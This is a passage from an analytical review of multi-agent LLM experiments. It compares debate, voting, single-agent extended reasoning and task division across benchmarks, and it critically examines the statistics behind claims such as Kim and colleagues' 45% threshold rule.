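The same experiment tests whether the content of the messages matters, by giving some agents messages about other questions, cut or repeated to the same length. These agents scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points below those in the real debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran a similar control on their mathematics problems and found the reverse: agents that read reasoning about unrelated problems scored 63.2%, while agents that read reasoning about the right problem scored 58.8%. The unrelated messages were coherent solutions, so reading them may have improved how the agents calculated. Even so, it is hard to argue that agents weigh each other's arguments if they do about as well when the arguments concern a different problem.

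In the MMLU-Pro experiment, a mixture-of-agents design, in which a model reads several drafts and combines them, scored about 7 points lower than voting did with the same number of tokens.

### Debate or longer thinking

A single agent can use its reasoning tokens on one longer chain of reasoning instead of sampling many answers. Tran and Kiela compared this approach with five team designs on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require linking several facts. The single agent and each team had the same cap on reasoning tokens, and each team divided its tokens among its members.

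In the sequential design, a planner breaks the question into steps and agents work through them in order. In the subtask design, agents work on separate parts at the same time. The roles design gives the whole question to two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the debate design, two debaters answer and criticise each other, then a judge chooses the answer. In the ensemble, agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer without a majority vote. The figures below are percentages correct, averaged over both question sets and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

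| Token cap | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

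The single agent has the best average in every row from 500 tokens upwards, though by 10,000 tokens it leads three of the team designs by less than a point. At 100 tokens, four of the five team designs beat it, and debate leads by 8 points. Tran and Kiela set this row aside because neither a single agent nor a team can do much useful reasoning on so small a budget.

Gemini's token accounting also helps explain debate's lead at 100 tokens. The lead averages about 2 points on the Qwen and DeepSeek models but 14 on the Gemini models, where Google treats the requested budget as a guide and not a hard limit. On FRAMES, the debate scored 64.9% and the single agent 36.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both were given a requested budget of 100 tokens, but reported usage for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 317 reasoning tokens for the debate and 84 for the single agent.

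Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better with debate on MuSiQue at every token cap. At 5,000 tokens, for example, debate scored 47.0% and a single agent 41.9%. The single agent seems to have stopped reasoning early. It wrote about the same amount of visible reasoning however high the cap was, while a team wrote more because it made several calls. When Tran and Kiela asked the single agent to consider several readings of the question before answering, its score rose to 45.5%, and the remaining gap was within the margin of error. The longer prompt didn't help the open models in the same way.

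A single agent and a team with the same token cap may not use the same number of tokens. With a cap of 10,000 tokens on FRAMES, Qwen3-30B used about 1,300 reasoning tokens as a single agent, 4,100 in debate and 5,600 in the ensemble. The single agent and the ensemble both scored 26.3%, and debate scored 24.0%. This strengthens the result for the single agent, which did at least as well with far fewer tokens.

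Tran and Kiela also compared the single agent with the sequential team question by question. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions given to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent got 124 right that the team got wrong, and the team got 72 right that the single agent got wrong. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's. That sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had missed, but it also led the team away from the question. Both the single agent and the team sometimes wrote the right answer in their reasoning and then gave a different one.

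Longer thinking was an even stronger alternative in the exam experiment by Bertalanič and Fortuna, which again used Qwen2.5-7B. The questions came from difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and econometrics.

| Method | Correct (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One short answer | 57.3 | 253 |
| One longer answer, with checking | 66.7 | 619 |
| Ten agents revising alone, then voting | 66.7 | 6,170 |
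| Ten agents debating, then voting | 60.7 | 17,401 |

The paper's main result is that isolated self-correction beat debate by 66.7% to 60.7%. Despite its name, isolated self-correction also uses ten agents and a vote. A single agent matched isolated self-correction with a tenth of the tokens, though the single agent's prompt was worded differently and gave it more room.

The six-point gap is not very secure, because it rests on 100 questions, each run three times. Debate scored 63%, 65% and 54% in the three runs, and in the second it beat self-correction by a point. At a higher temperature, which makes a model's answers more varied, debate scored 61.7% and self-correction 60.0%. The broader pattern is more persuasive, because self-correction scored higher than debate for all three models on both question sets at the original temperature. The gap was largest for Ministral 3 8B, a small Mistral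 model, which scored 48.3% on the mathematics problems with self-correction and 20.7% with debate.

Nor is one long answer always enough. On the mathematics problems it raised Qwen's score only to 43.5%, well short of either ten-agent method.

### More rounds and more agreement

Extra rounds usually made debate less accurate. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, the 14-pair average fell from 71.5% after two rounds to 69.5% after three and 69.1% after five. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to ten, using three copies of Llama 3 8B on yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy fell slightly as rounds were added, then jumped at the tenth. Nothing in the set-up explains why only the tenth round would help, so the jump may well be due to chance. Adding agents tended to raise accuracy slightly, much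 as adding votes would.

The exceptions come from models whose first answers were poor. On the large-number mathematics problems, Qwen's debates improved with every round, perhaps because the prompt had limited the first answer to four lines and each new round gave the model more space to reason. Ministral's accuracy on the same problems fell from 27.7% to 18.3% in debate, then rose to 20.7%, whereas its agents improved with each revision when they worked alone.

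Accuracy seems to depend more on what agents see before they commit to an answer than on how long they talk. In Kaesberg and colleagues' default set-up, one agent writes a draft and the others respond, but they tended to polish the draft instead of writing their own. Making every agent write a first draft independently raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average. Also removing the discussion, so that agents saw only one another's latest solutions, raised it by 7.4 points over the default. Telling agents to be more critical had no reliable effect.

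The title question of that paper is whether teams should vote or talk until enough of them agree. Voting did better by 13.2 points on reasoning tasks, and consensus did better by 2.8 on knowledge tasks. The 13.2-point figure needs caution because it averages leads of 13.1, 0.2 and 26.4 points on three sets of questions. The largest lead, on murder mysteries, arose partly because the 8-billion-parameter model failed to follow its instructions under the consensus rules. With the 70-billion-parameter version, which followed them, the large lead disappeared.

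Debate also makes wrong answers look better supported. On the 250 MMLU-Pro questions, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that all five debaters ended on the same wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A designer therefore can't assume that a unanimous debate is as reliable as a unanimous vote. The roughly sevenfold difference between these rates overstates the difference in reliability if, as seems likely, debaters also agree on right answers more often.

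Bertalanič and Fortuna found the same thing on their exam questions. On average, 90.1% of the debating Qwen agents agreed with their team's answer, compared with 81.7% of those revising alone, but the debaters were right less often. The agents' stated confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the mathematics problems, Qwen's average confidence before any debate was 99.1 out of 100 when it was right and 97.6 when it was wrong, so weighting answers by confidence would have made little difference.

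### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reexamined the results tables of nine studies, including those by Choi and colleagues and by Tran and colleagues, to see how often the choice of baseline matters. Five of the studies had compared the same teams with both repeated sampling and a single greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. They provided 318 pairs of comparisons. Teams beat the greedy answer in 123 pairs, but in 53 of those they did not beat repeated sampling.

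The audit estimates that only 15 of the 53 leads were large enough to distinguish from chance, so they cannot all be treated as real gains that came from sampling. More fundamentally, teams failed to beat even a single greedy answer in 195 of the 318 pairs. Across all 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, teams trailed by 4.2 points on average and were ahead in about a quarter.

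One person wrote the audit, chose how to classify other researchers' experiments, and didn't check every extracted number by hand. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of claims made for multi-agent systems, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 team configurations. The averages therefore describe these nine studies and don't show how often teams help in general.

Small decisions about which results to include can also change the sign of a result. The audit took the sequential design and debate from Tran and Kiela's experiments, and together they trail the single agent by 0.7 points. Without the sequential design, which the audit describes as closer to one agent refining its work, debate alone leads by 0.2 points. That lead depends on the result at the 100-token budget, since debate trails by about 1.4 points over the five larger budgets.

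A similar problem arises in the other direction when inventors test their own systems. One method in the audit beat its rivals by 8.9 points in the paper that introduced it, but trailed by 2.4 points when others evaluated it later.

The differences between the studies' results also can't be attributed only to how they matched budgets. Teams trailed by 3.1 points when Choi and colleagues matched the number of first answers, but that experiment also used smaller models and easier questions than the one that matched reasoning tokens. Separating these causes would require rerunning the same systems under several kinds of budget.

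### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far behind the leading systems of late 2026. All of the experiments used questions that a model can answer in a few paragraphs.

The few tests on larger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, Choi and colleagues found that debate and voting scored within half a point of each other on school mathematics and on continuing everyday scenes. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested the same model on their large-number problems, where it scored 58.6% in debate and 63.0% when agents revised alone. By the end of the debates, an average of 96.5% of agents agreed with their team's answer. With Llama 3 70B, Kaesberg and colleagues found only a few cases in which discussion beat a single agent reasoning step by step.

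The newest model in this group, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.1% on MuSiQue when working alone and 48.9% in Tran and Kiela's sequential team, both with no cap on thinking. Tran and Kiela didn't report a result with this model for debate, the design that had worked best with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These experiments are also limited by the kind of question they use, and using larger models doesn't change that. An exam question gives every agent the same short text, so dividing up the work saves little. Results on such questions provide some evidence about whether discussion improves judgement, but very little about how agents would handle a task that takes hours, needs tools or doesn't fit in one context.

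### Where debate might still help

Supporters of debate can reasonably object that copies of one model are the worst possible team, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Mixing models should help if the added models are accurate enough, but there is little direct evidence. In an exploratory run on 250 questions, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B. The correlation between the agents' errors fell by 0.175, but the vote improved by only 0.3 points. One pair of small models is too little evidence to show whether mixing helps, and because the run tested voting, it doesn't show whether different models would argue more usefully.

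Choi and colleagues gave agents running on one model different personas, such as doctor, lawyer and mathematician. On medical questions, debate scored 84.2% and voting 82.4%, one of the better results for debate in their paper. On school mathematics, agents with similar personas scored 80.3% in debate and 93.7% in a vote.

Another defence of teams is that real contexts are messier than exam questions. Tran and Kiela had predicted that teams would catch up when a single agent can't use its context well, and they tested this by damaging the text. With Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue, the single agent scored 26.0% on intact text and the sequential team scored 22.9%. After they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the team scored 22.5% and the single agent 20.0%. The team also led by about one percentage point when they replaced 70% of the words with a blank marker.

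This supports the prediction, but the test is quite different from the situation that designers worry about. It corrupted the model's own reasoning, between writing and answering, rather than documents supplied to the model. Few agents in use will have most of their own notes replaced by random words. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic is closer to ordinary clutter, and the single agent stayed ahead in that test even with thirty such sentences.

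Another approach is to change the debate so that agents keep correct answers. In the ideal version from Choi and colleagues, an agent never gives up a right answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, this version averaged 82.9% after five rounds, against 70.8% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for a plain vote. Debate could therefore improve if agents could tell which answers to keep.

In one of the two practical versions, an agent keeps its answer whenever it matches the majority's. In the other, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. After five rounds, their average accuracy was 75.2% and 75.8%, respectively. Both versions recovered most of the accuracy lost in ordinary debate, but neither did as well as voting at the start without any debate.

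Finally, a team could vote first and debate only when the answers differ. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested this on 300 MuSiQue questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. Each method could write at most 960 tokens per question. They drew three answers, ran a debate as well, and counted the questions on which the debate corrected a wrong vote or spoiled a right one:

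| First three answers | Llama: corrected / spoiled | Ministral: corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 17 / 18 | 5 / 8 |
| Two against one | 14 / 17 | 8 / 16 |
| All different | 16 / 2 | 14 / 9 |

Debate corrected more answers than it spoiled only when all three answers differed. In those cases the vote was right less than a fifth of the time, so there were few correct answers for debate to overturn. These cases made up about a quarter of the questions for Llama and a third for Ministral. Debating only these questions gave an accuracy of 45.0% for Llama and 50.7% for Ministral, which is 1.3 and 1.7 points higher than the better of always voting and always debating. Neither gain is statistically significant.

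A perfect rule for when to debate would have reached 56.0% and 58.0%. The simple rule falls so far short because disagreement doesn't reveal most of the cases in which debate would help. For Llama, 17 of the 47 corrections came on questions where all three first answers made the same mistake, and another 14 came on two-to-one splits. (According to the abstract, 66% of the helpful cases were unanimous, but the paper's counts give that figure only if the splits are included.) Hu and colleagues also tried to find the wrong answers with little computation by asking Llama to criticise its unanimous answers. It changed its answer in all 127 cases, right or wrong, possibly because the prompt required it to give a reason why the answer might be mistaken.

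Voting and debate had the same limit of 960 tokens, but the votes typically used fewer than 120 tokens per question and the debates used more than 400. When three answers all differ, a designer could use the tokens for a debate on several more votes instead, and would need to try that before concluding that the agents should debate.

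## Experiments on dividing tasks that need tools

A task that needs searches, files or a running program gives a team more to divide than an exam question does, because agents can gather different facts at the same time. Kim and colleagues ran the largest controlled test of this. They posted a first version of the paper in December 2025 and published the final one in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in their five arrangements (single, independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid) on six benchmarks. This gave 260 configurations, each combining one model, one arrangement and one benchmark. Within a benchmark, every arrangement had the same tools and task instructions.

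### Six kinds of work

Whether a team helped depended mostly on the task. Changes in the table are relative to the single agent's average success, so the +80.8% on financial questions is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the −70.0% on crafting is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%.

| Benchmark | Task | One agent succeeds | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Answer an entry-level analyst's questions | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
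| BrowseComp-Plus | Find facts spread over several websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench | Do office work such as email and scheduling | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Run a computer from the command line | 34% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 52% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
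| PlanCraft | Craft objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The only large gain is on the financial questions. Most teams do slightly worse on software repair, and all do much worse on crafting.

The independent arrangement, which merges outputs without a vote, came last on five of the six benchmarks, but it gained 57% on financial questions. Graders marked those answers against experts' lists of points, and three answers joined together may cover more of the points.

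Kim and colleagues explain the contrast between finance and crafting with two traces. In the crafting trace, a single agent makes a diorite wall in three turns: it looks up the recipe, moves six diorite blocks to the crafting grid, and crafts. A centralised team splits the same job among three agents. One researches the recipe, which takes a single lookup. Another checks the inventory, which every agent can already see. The third does the crafting, the only part that needed doing. In the finance trace, three agents can research the merger report's separate subjects at the same time.

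The explanation is plausible, but two traces are too few to establish it. An orchestrator could have given the whole crafting job to one worker, so some of the loss may come from poor delegation. Decentralised teams have no orchestrator and still lost 41.5%, so poor delegation can't explain all of it. The set-up may also have hurt centralised teams, because their workers had to report back after at most three steps, which would interrupt any longer crafting job.

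### What the teams cost

Kim and colleagues measured the cost of each arrangement in several ways:

| | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| "Successes per 1,000 tokens" | 67.7 | 42.4 | 23.9 | 21.5 | 13.6 |

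On average, the best team beat a single agent by about one percentage point and took more than three times as many turns. The success row seems to have been calculated before the two newest benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, were added, since 46.6% is exactly the single agent's average on the other four. The tasks differ too much for an average to predict the result on any one of them, but it does show how much extra work a team does when nobody has checked whether the task suits it.

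The overhead row can be calculated from the number of turns, but Kim and colleagues also describe the same figures as multiples of the token budget and as counts of messages between agents, which are different quantities. A turn may be one line or a page, so an overhead of 515% doesn't necessarily mean that a team uses, and is billed for, six times as many tokens.

The figures in the last row can't mean what their label suggests. One task yields at most one success, and Kim and colleagues put the average at 4,800 tokens per task, so a single agent would achieve about 0.1 successes per 1,000 tokens. If the row instead gives percentage points of success, it implies about 690 tokens per task for the single agent and 3,300 for the hybrid, which contradicts the statement that every system had the same token total. The ratios may still be informative, and they put the single agent's success per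 token at five times the hybrid's.

The doubt about budgets affects the finance result most. According to Kim and colleagues, the single agent got extra rounds to compensate for working alone. But their list of settings limits it to 10 steps, while three workers taking three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. A single agent with 45 steps might also have covered the merger properly, but the experiment didn't include one.

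Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule for unequal budgets, the teams' losses on the crafting tasks are more reliable findings than their gains on the finance tasks, because the teams did worse at crafting despite having larger budgets.

Turns also rise quickly with team size. Kim and colleagues fit a curve through the averages for their arrangements, where n is the number of agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

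The curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. From this, the researchers conclude that each agent has too little capacity left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. That limit is not firm. The curve is based on very few team sizes and doesn't account for how the agents are arranged, even though three independent agents take 11.4 turns and three debating ones take 26.1. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and centralised teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro still gained a little beyond five.

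Better design can reduce the overhead. In *Multi-Agent Coordination Adaptation via Structure-Guided Orchestration*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a system to choose which agents to call. It used 43% fewer tokens than other adaptive teams, but this was on questions that need no tools.

### Errors removed and errors added

Kim and colleagues sorted the errors in their traces into four kinds. The figures are percentages, and the single agent's is given as a range because its rate varied.

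| Kind of error | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7 | 16.8 | 11.5 | 9.1 | not given |
| Numbers drifting by more than 5% | 20.9–24.1 | 23.2 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 26.4 |
| Omitting something already established | 15.8–25.2 | 24.1 | 11.2 | 8.3 | not given |
| Coordination failure | none possible | 0 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.4 |

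The centralised team made far fewer omissions than the single agent, which is surprising because messages lose information. Kim and colleagues credit the orchestrator, which combines the workers' findings. They report a 66.8% reduction, measured from about the top of the single agent's range. Measured from the bottom of the range, the reduction is 47%, which is still large.

The hybrid shows the opposite side of coordination. Coordination failures rise to 12.4%, and rounding errors spread from agent to agent.

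Kim and colleagues credit cross-checking with cutting factual errors by an average of 22.7%, and by 31.4% on the financial questions, where numbers are easy to verify. Independent agents, which do no checking, made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent. But teams that check also take two to four times as many turns as the independent agents, and the extra turns could reduce errors even without checking, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of checking. Fewer factual errors also didn't lead to more finished tasks on average, since centralised teams succeeded 46.3% of the time and single agents 46.6%.

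### The 45% rule

The best-known finding is a rule for when to stop adding agents. If a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of a set of tasks, a team is unlikely to do better. Kim and colleagues derive the rule from a regression, an equation that predicts each configuration's success from features such as the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. The part that matters here is

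effect of adding agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × single-agent success

with success measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect reaches zero at 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which they convert back to a success rate of about 45%.

The statistical support for this rule is weaker than it first looks. Kim and colleagues call it their most robust finding because single-agent success stays significant after two corrections, one for similarity between configurations on the same benchmark (p = 0.004) and one for the number of terms tested (p = 0.018). But those p-values are for the single-agent success term by itself, which only means that models that do well alone also tend to do well in teams. The rule depends on a different term, which makes extra agents less useful as single-agent success rises. After the same corrections, that term's p-values are 0.105 and 0.084, both above the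 usual threshold of 0.05. The 0.040 in the formula is also uncertain, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be some way from 45%.

A test on new benchmarks is more persuasive, because the threshold of about 45% was already in the first version, before Kim and colleagues added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. They tested eight models on each and report that the rule was right in 94% of the 16 cases. The published scores give the same result, 15 out of 16, if a team counts as helping whenever the best of the four team designs beats the single agent.

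This way of counting favors teams. Each score is based on only 20 tasks, so a single agent's low score may be due to bad luck, and the best of four team scores is likely to have benefited from good luck. If all five designs had a true success rate of 30% and their scores varied independently, the best team would still beat the single agent about three times in four.

Comparing the single agent with the average of the four teams avoids choosing a team that did best by luck. The team average was lower in all seven cases where the single agent scored 45% or more. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, fixed 70% of the software faults alone and between 30% and 55% in teams. The team average was higher in six of the nine cases where the single agent scored below 45%. GPT-5 nano improved most, fixing 5% of the faults alone and between 25% and 35% in teams. The rule is therefore good at predicting when a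 team won't help, but only moderately good at predicting when it will.

Every model had the same 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the models that gained were still mostly weak ones, while those that lost were mostly strong. Differences between kinds of task can't explain this pattern. They could explain the threshold seen across benchmarks, because the financial questions are both hard for one agent and easy to divide, while crafting is neither.

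Sajjadi Mohammadabadi raises a different objection, about how gains are measured. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so gains must shrink as success rises. The odds of success are a fairer measure, since going from 50% to 67% and going from 90% to 95% both roughly double them. This is a good reason to distrust the exact position of the threshold, but it can't explain why strong models did worse in teams, because a ceiling on gains can't cause a loss.

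In the published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". That seems about right, since decentralised teams still gained 5.6% on office work, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time.

### Newer models and other tests

Kim and colleagues also ran three newer models on the web research benchmark. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

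| Model | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 35 | 48 | 48 | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 40 | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34 | 36 | 40 | 48 | 40 |

These results fit the rule. GPT-5.2, whose success rate alone was at the threshold, gained 3 points from its best team, while the two Gemini models gained 14 each. All three models have the same score on the general ability index that Kim and colleagues use, so an agent's success on the task itself seems to be a better guide to how much a team will help. Stronger models may since have raised single-agent success on this benchmark, in which case the rule would predict smaller gains.

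Mixing models within a team did little to overcome the threshold. Centralised teams that combined a strong and a weak model scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the strong model, while mixed decentralised teams scored 2 points higher.

Two tests by other researchers fit the rule less well. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) applies it to customer service, where the agent needs information that the user reveals turn by turn. A single agent was better at every level of ability, and much cheaper. This was true even below 45%, where a team should have helped according to the rule, although only two results were clearly in that range. The orchestrator also planned without seeing descriptions of the tools, which probably made its job harder.

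*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) covers eleven models, from GPT-5 down to small open ones. The weakest models lost the most from working together, succeeding about half as often as they did alone. Strong models also did worse together, but by a smaller margin. If weak models gain the most from a team on some tasks and lose the most on others, low single-agent success isn't a sufficient reason to use a team, since a model that needs help may also be bad at coordinating.

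### Error amplification, tools and the equation

In Google's January 2026 summary of the study, Kim and colleagues wrote that independent agents amplified errors by 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. They described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The 17.2 figure has little to do with how often teams fail. A single agent already fails on 53% of tasks, so no team could fail 17 times as often.

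The later version describes the figure as an estimate, based on the tokens in traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The amplification is between 1.1 and 1.3 when measured in failed tasks. The definition is also hard to reconcile with the table of errors, where independent agents have the highest amplification but no coordination failures. Amplification has no significant effect on success by itself in the regression (p = 0.658). Its interaction with single-agent success is significant (p = 0.030), but not after correction for the number of terms tested.

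Kim and colleagues' results give little support to their claim that tasks with many tools hurt teams more. On office work, which has 16 tools, most teams scored close to the single agent, while the worst losses came on crafting, which has 4. The relevant regression term is no longer statistically significant after correcting for shared benchmarks. Its sign is also puzzling, because taken alone the term lowers the predicted score of efficient systems on tool-heavy tasks, and the single agent is the most efficient of the five systems.

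Both interactions shrank between the first version and the final one, as did the share of the variation in success that the whole equation could predict on held-out configurations (its cross-validated R²):

| | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
| Cross-validated R² | 0.513 | 0.373 |
| Single-agent success × number of agents | −0.408 | −0.236 |
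| Efficiency × number of tools | −0.330 | −0.096 |

Most of the remaining predictive power comes from variables other than coordination. An equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches an R² of 0.360. Adding the coordination measures, single-agent success and all the interactions raises it to 0.373. The Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra terms, ranks the full equation last of the four that Kim and colleagues compare. One reason may be that each arrangement has a single value for measures such as overhead and amplification, applied to every benchmark. These measures can therefore do little more than identify the arrangement.

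Kim and colleagues report that the equation picks the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. Those configurations came from benchmarks used to fit the equation. For all three newer models, it picked the hybrid, which scored 6 to 9 points below the best team. A developer would do better to test a single agent and one or two teams on a sample of the real work.

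### Small agents against a larger model

A team might also be worthwhile if it let cheap models do the work of an expensive one. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, tested this with Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The team of agents has an orchestrator and three workers, all with 8 billion parameters. There is one worker each for searching the web, running code and reading files. The workers never communicate with each other. They write their results to a shared memory, and the orchestrator reads a short summary of the work so far before each step.

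The comparison systems are single agents with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters that call the same tools themselves. GAIA contains practical research tasks, some with attached files. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, AIME has competition mathematics, and MuSiQue has questions that require linking several facts. The figures are percentages of correct answers. The average delay also covers a fifth benchmark, on which every system scored below 7%.

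| System | GAIA | MuSiQue | GPQA | AIME | Delay per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 8B agent | 21.8 | 13.0 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 24.8 s |
| Team of 8B agents | 23.0 | 14.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 8.5 s |
| One 32B agent | 23.0 | 15.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 34.3 s |

The small team roughly matched the large model on three benchmarks, beat it on mathematics, and took a quarter of the time. In these runs, the single agents and the orchestrator reasoned at length before acting. When Żywot and colleagues switched that reasoning off, the team was still about four times as fast but fell well behind on GAIA, scoring 12.7% against the large model's 20.6%.

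It is less clear whether division of labour produced the match. On AIME, the orchestrator made no tool calls once it reasoned before acting, so the workers did nothing, and on GPQA it made five calls across 198 questions. The team beat the single small agent by a wide margin only on these two benchmarks. On GAIA and MuSiQue, where the workers were busy, the team led by two questions on each.

The shared memory seems to matter more than the coding worker. When Żywot and colleagues removed the memory, the team's score fell from 55.0% to 36.7% on AIME and from 58.6% to 50.5% on GPQA, although it rose by 4 points on MuSiQue. Removing the coding worker raised the AIME score to 60.0%. The memory also helps explain the team's speed. A single agent rereads its whole history before every step, including the raw text of every search result, while the team's orchestrator reads only the summary kept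 in the shared memory. The team therefore used between 9,100 and 11,700 tokens per question, compared with 19,500 for the single small agent. A single agent could keep a summary too, but Żywot and colleagues didn't test one, so it's unclear how much of the saving requires a team.

The smallest workers did about as well as the largest. With an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator, the GAIA score was 23.0% whether the workers had 1.7 or 8 billion parameters, and 23.6% when they had 32 billion. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, however, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers in all three model families, by 2 to 5 points. The results probably differ because a worker in the small team handles one request and returns, whereas workers in the web research teams have to decide for themselves what to look for over several steps.

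### A million small steps

The strongest result in favour of division comes from the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which looks as unsuitable as crafting because each move depends on the one before it. MAKER, the system by Meyerson and colleagues, made over a million moves without an error by voting on each one. Leading reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution by themselves had become unreliable beyond five or six disks (at most 63 moves).

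The crafting team split one short job into roles, while MAKER splits a long job into single moves. Each MAKER agent receives the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. It returns its move and the resulting position, which go to the next agents. The position contains everything that matters about the past, so the next agents don't need a longer history. Dependence between steps therefore doesn't in itself prevent a task from being divided, as long as each handover can be both short and complete.

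Meyerson and colleagues also show how to choose a model for such work. They measured error rates on a sample of single moves and found that small models without extended reasoning did about as well as more advanced ones. The rates also stayed stable as the puzzle grew, so they could use them to calculate how many votes each model would need and its likely cost. By this estimate, GPT-4.1-mini was thousands of dollars cheaper than the other commercial options. The measurements also supported their decision to discard long answers, because the error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for ordinary answers and about 1 in 10 for those over roughly 700 tokens.

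Meyerson and colleagues describe the result as a "multi-agent advantage", a solution that no single agent could reach. That claim holds only because the test forbids tools. They acknowledge that an agent with a code interpreter can solve the puzzle in a few lines of code. They chose the puzzle to measure how long models can follow instructions without making a mistake.

Voting on tiny steps also fails on a puzzle that is only slightly different. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, used Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces have to change places, and again supplied the winning strategy. They gave each move to a separate call of OpenAI's o4-mini and accepted an answer once it led by three votes:

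| Moves required | Without voting | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

These puzzles are thousands of times shorter than the one MAKER solved, but the errors cluster on a few moves. The model is wrong more than half the time on those moves and almost never on most others, so extra votes don't help. An agent that sees only the present position also can't detect earlier mistakes. GPT-5.2 had its own hard moves. With voting, it solved a 288-move version in 96% of runs and a 255-move version in none.

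The lookahead column shows Pushkin and Abbé's remedy. When the first votes on a move disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system votes on what those plans have in common. A bad move tends to cause contradictions a few moves later, which the model can then correct. Lookahead thus restores some of the context lost through extreme division. Different models also fail on different moves, so a mixed team might get past steps where copies of one model fail, though Pushkin and Abbé didn't test that.

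They tested a simpler alternative, in which a model solves as many moves as it can, then starts again with an empty context from the position it has reached. Giving every move to a separate call usually worked better. But GPT-5.2, the strongest model for which they report this comparison, did better with restarts on the harder puzzles.

These puzzles all come with a complete list of steps, and Meyerson and colleagues treat finding such a list as a separate, unsolved problem. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, they had agents propose ways to split the problem in two and other agents vote on the proposals, repeating this until the pieces were small enough to solve. They call the results promising. However, there are known ways to split a multiplication problem, and any proposed answer is easy to check, whereas agents dividing up a merger report would be voting on what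 the report should cover.

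## Experiments on agents checking other agents' work

The agent-scaling experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of cross-checking from that of extra turns. Other researchers isolate the effect of checking by keeping the work the same and changing who reviews it, what the reviewer can see, or what happens to work that fails the check.

### Four kinds of check

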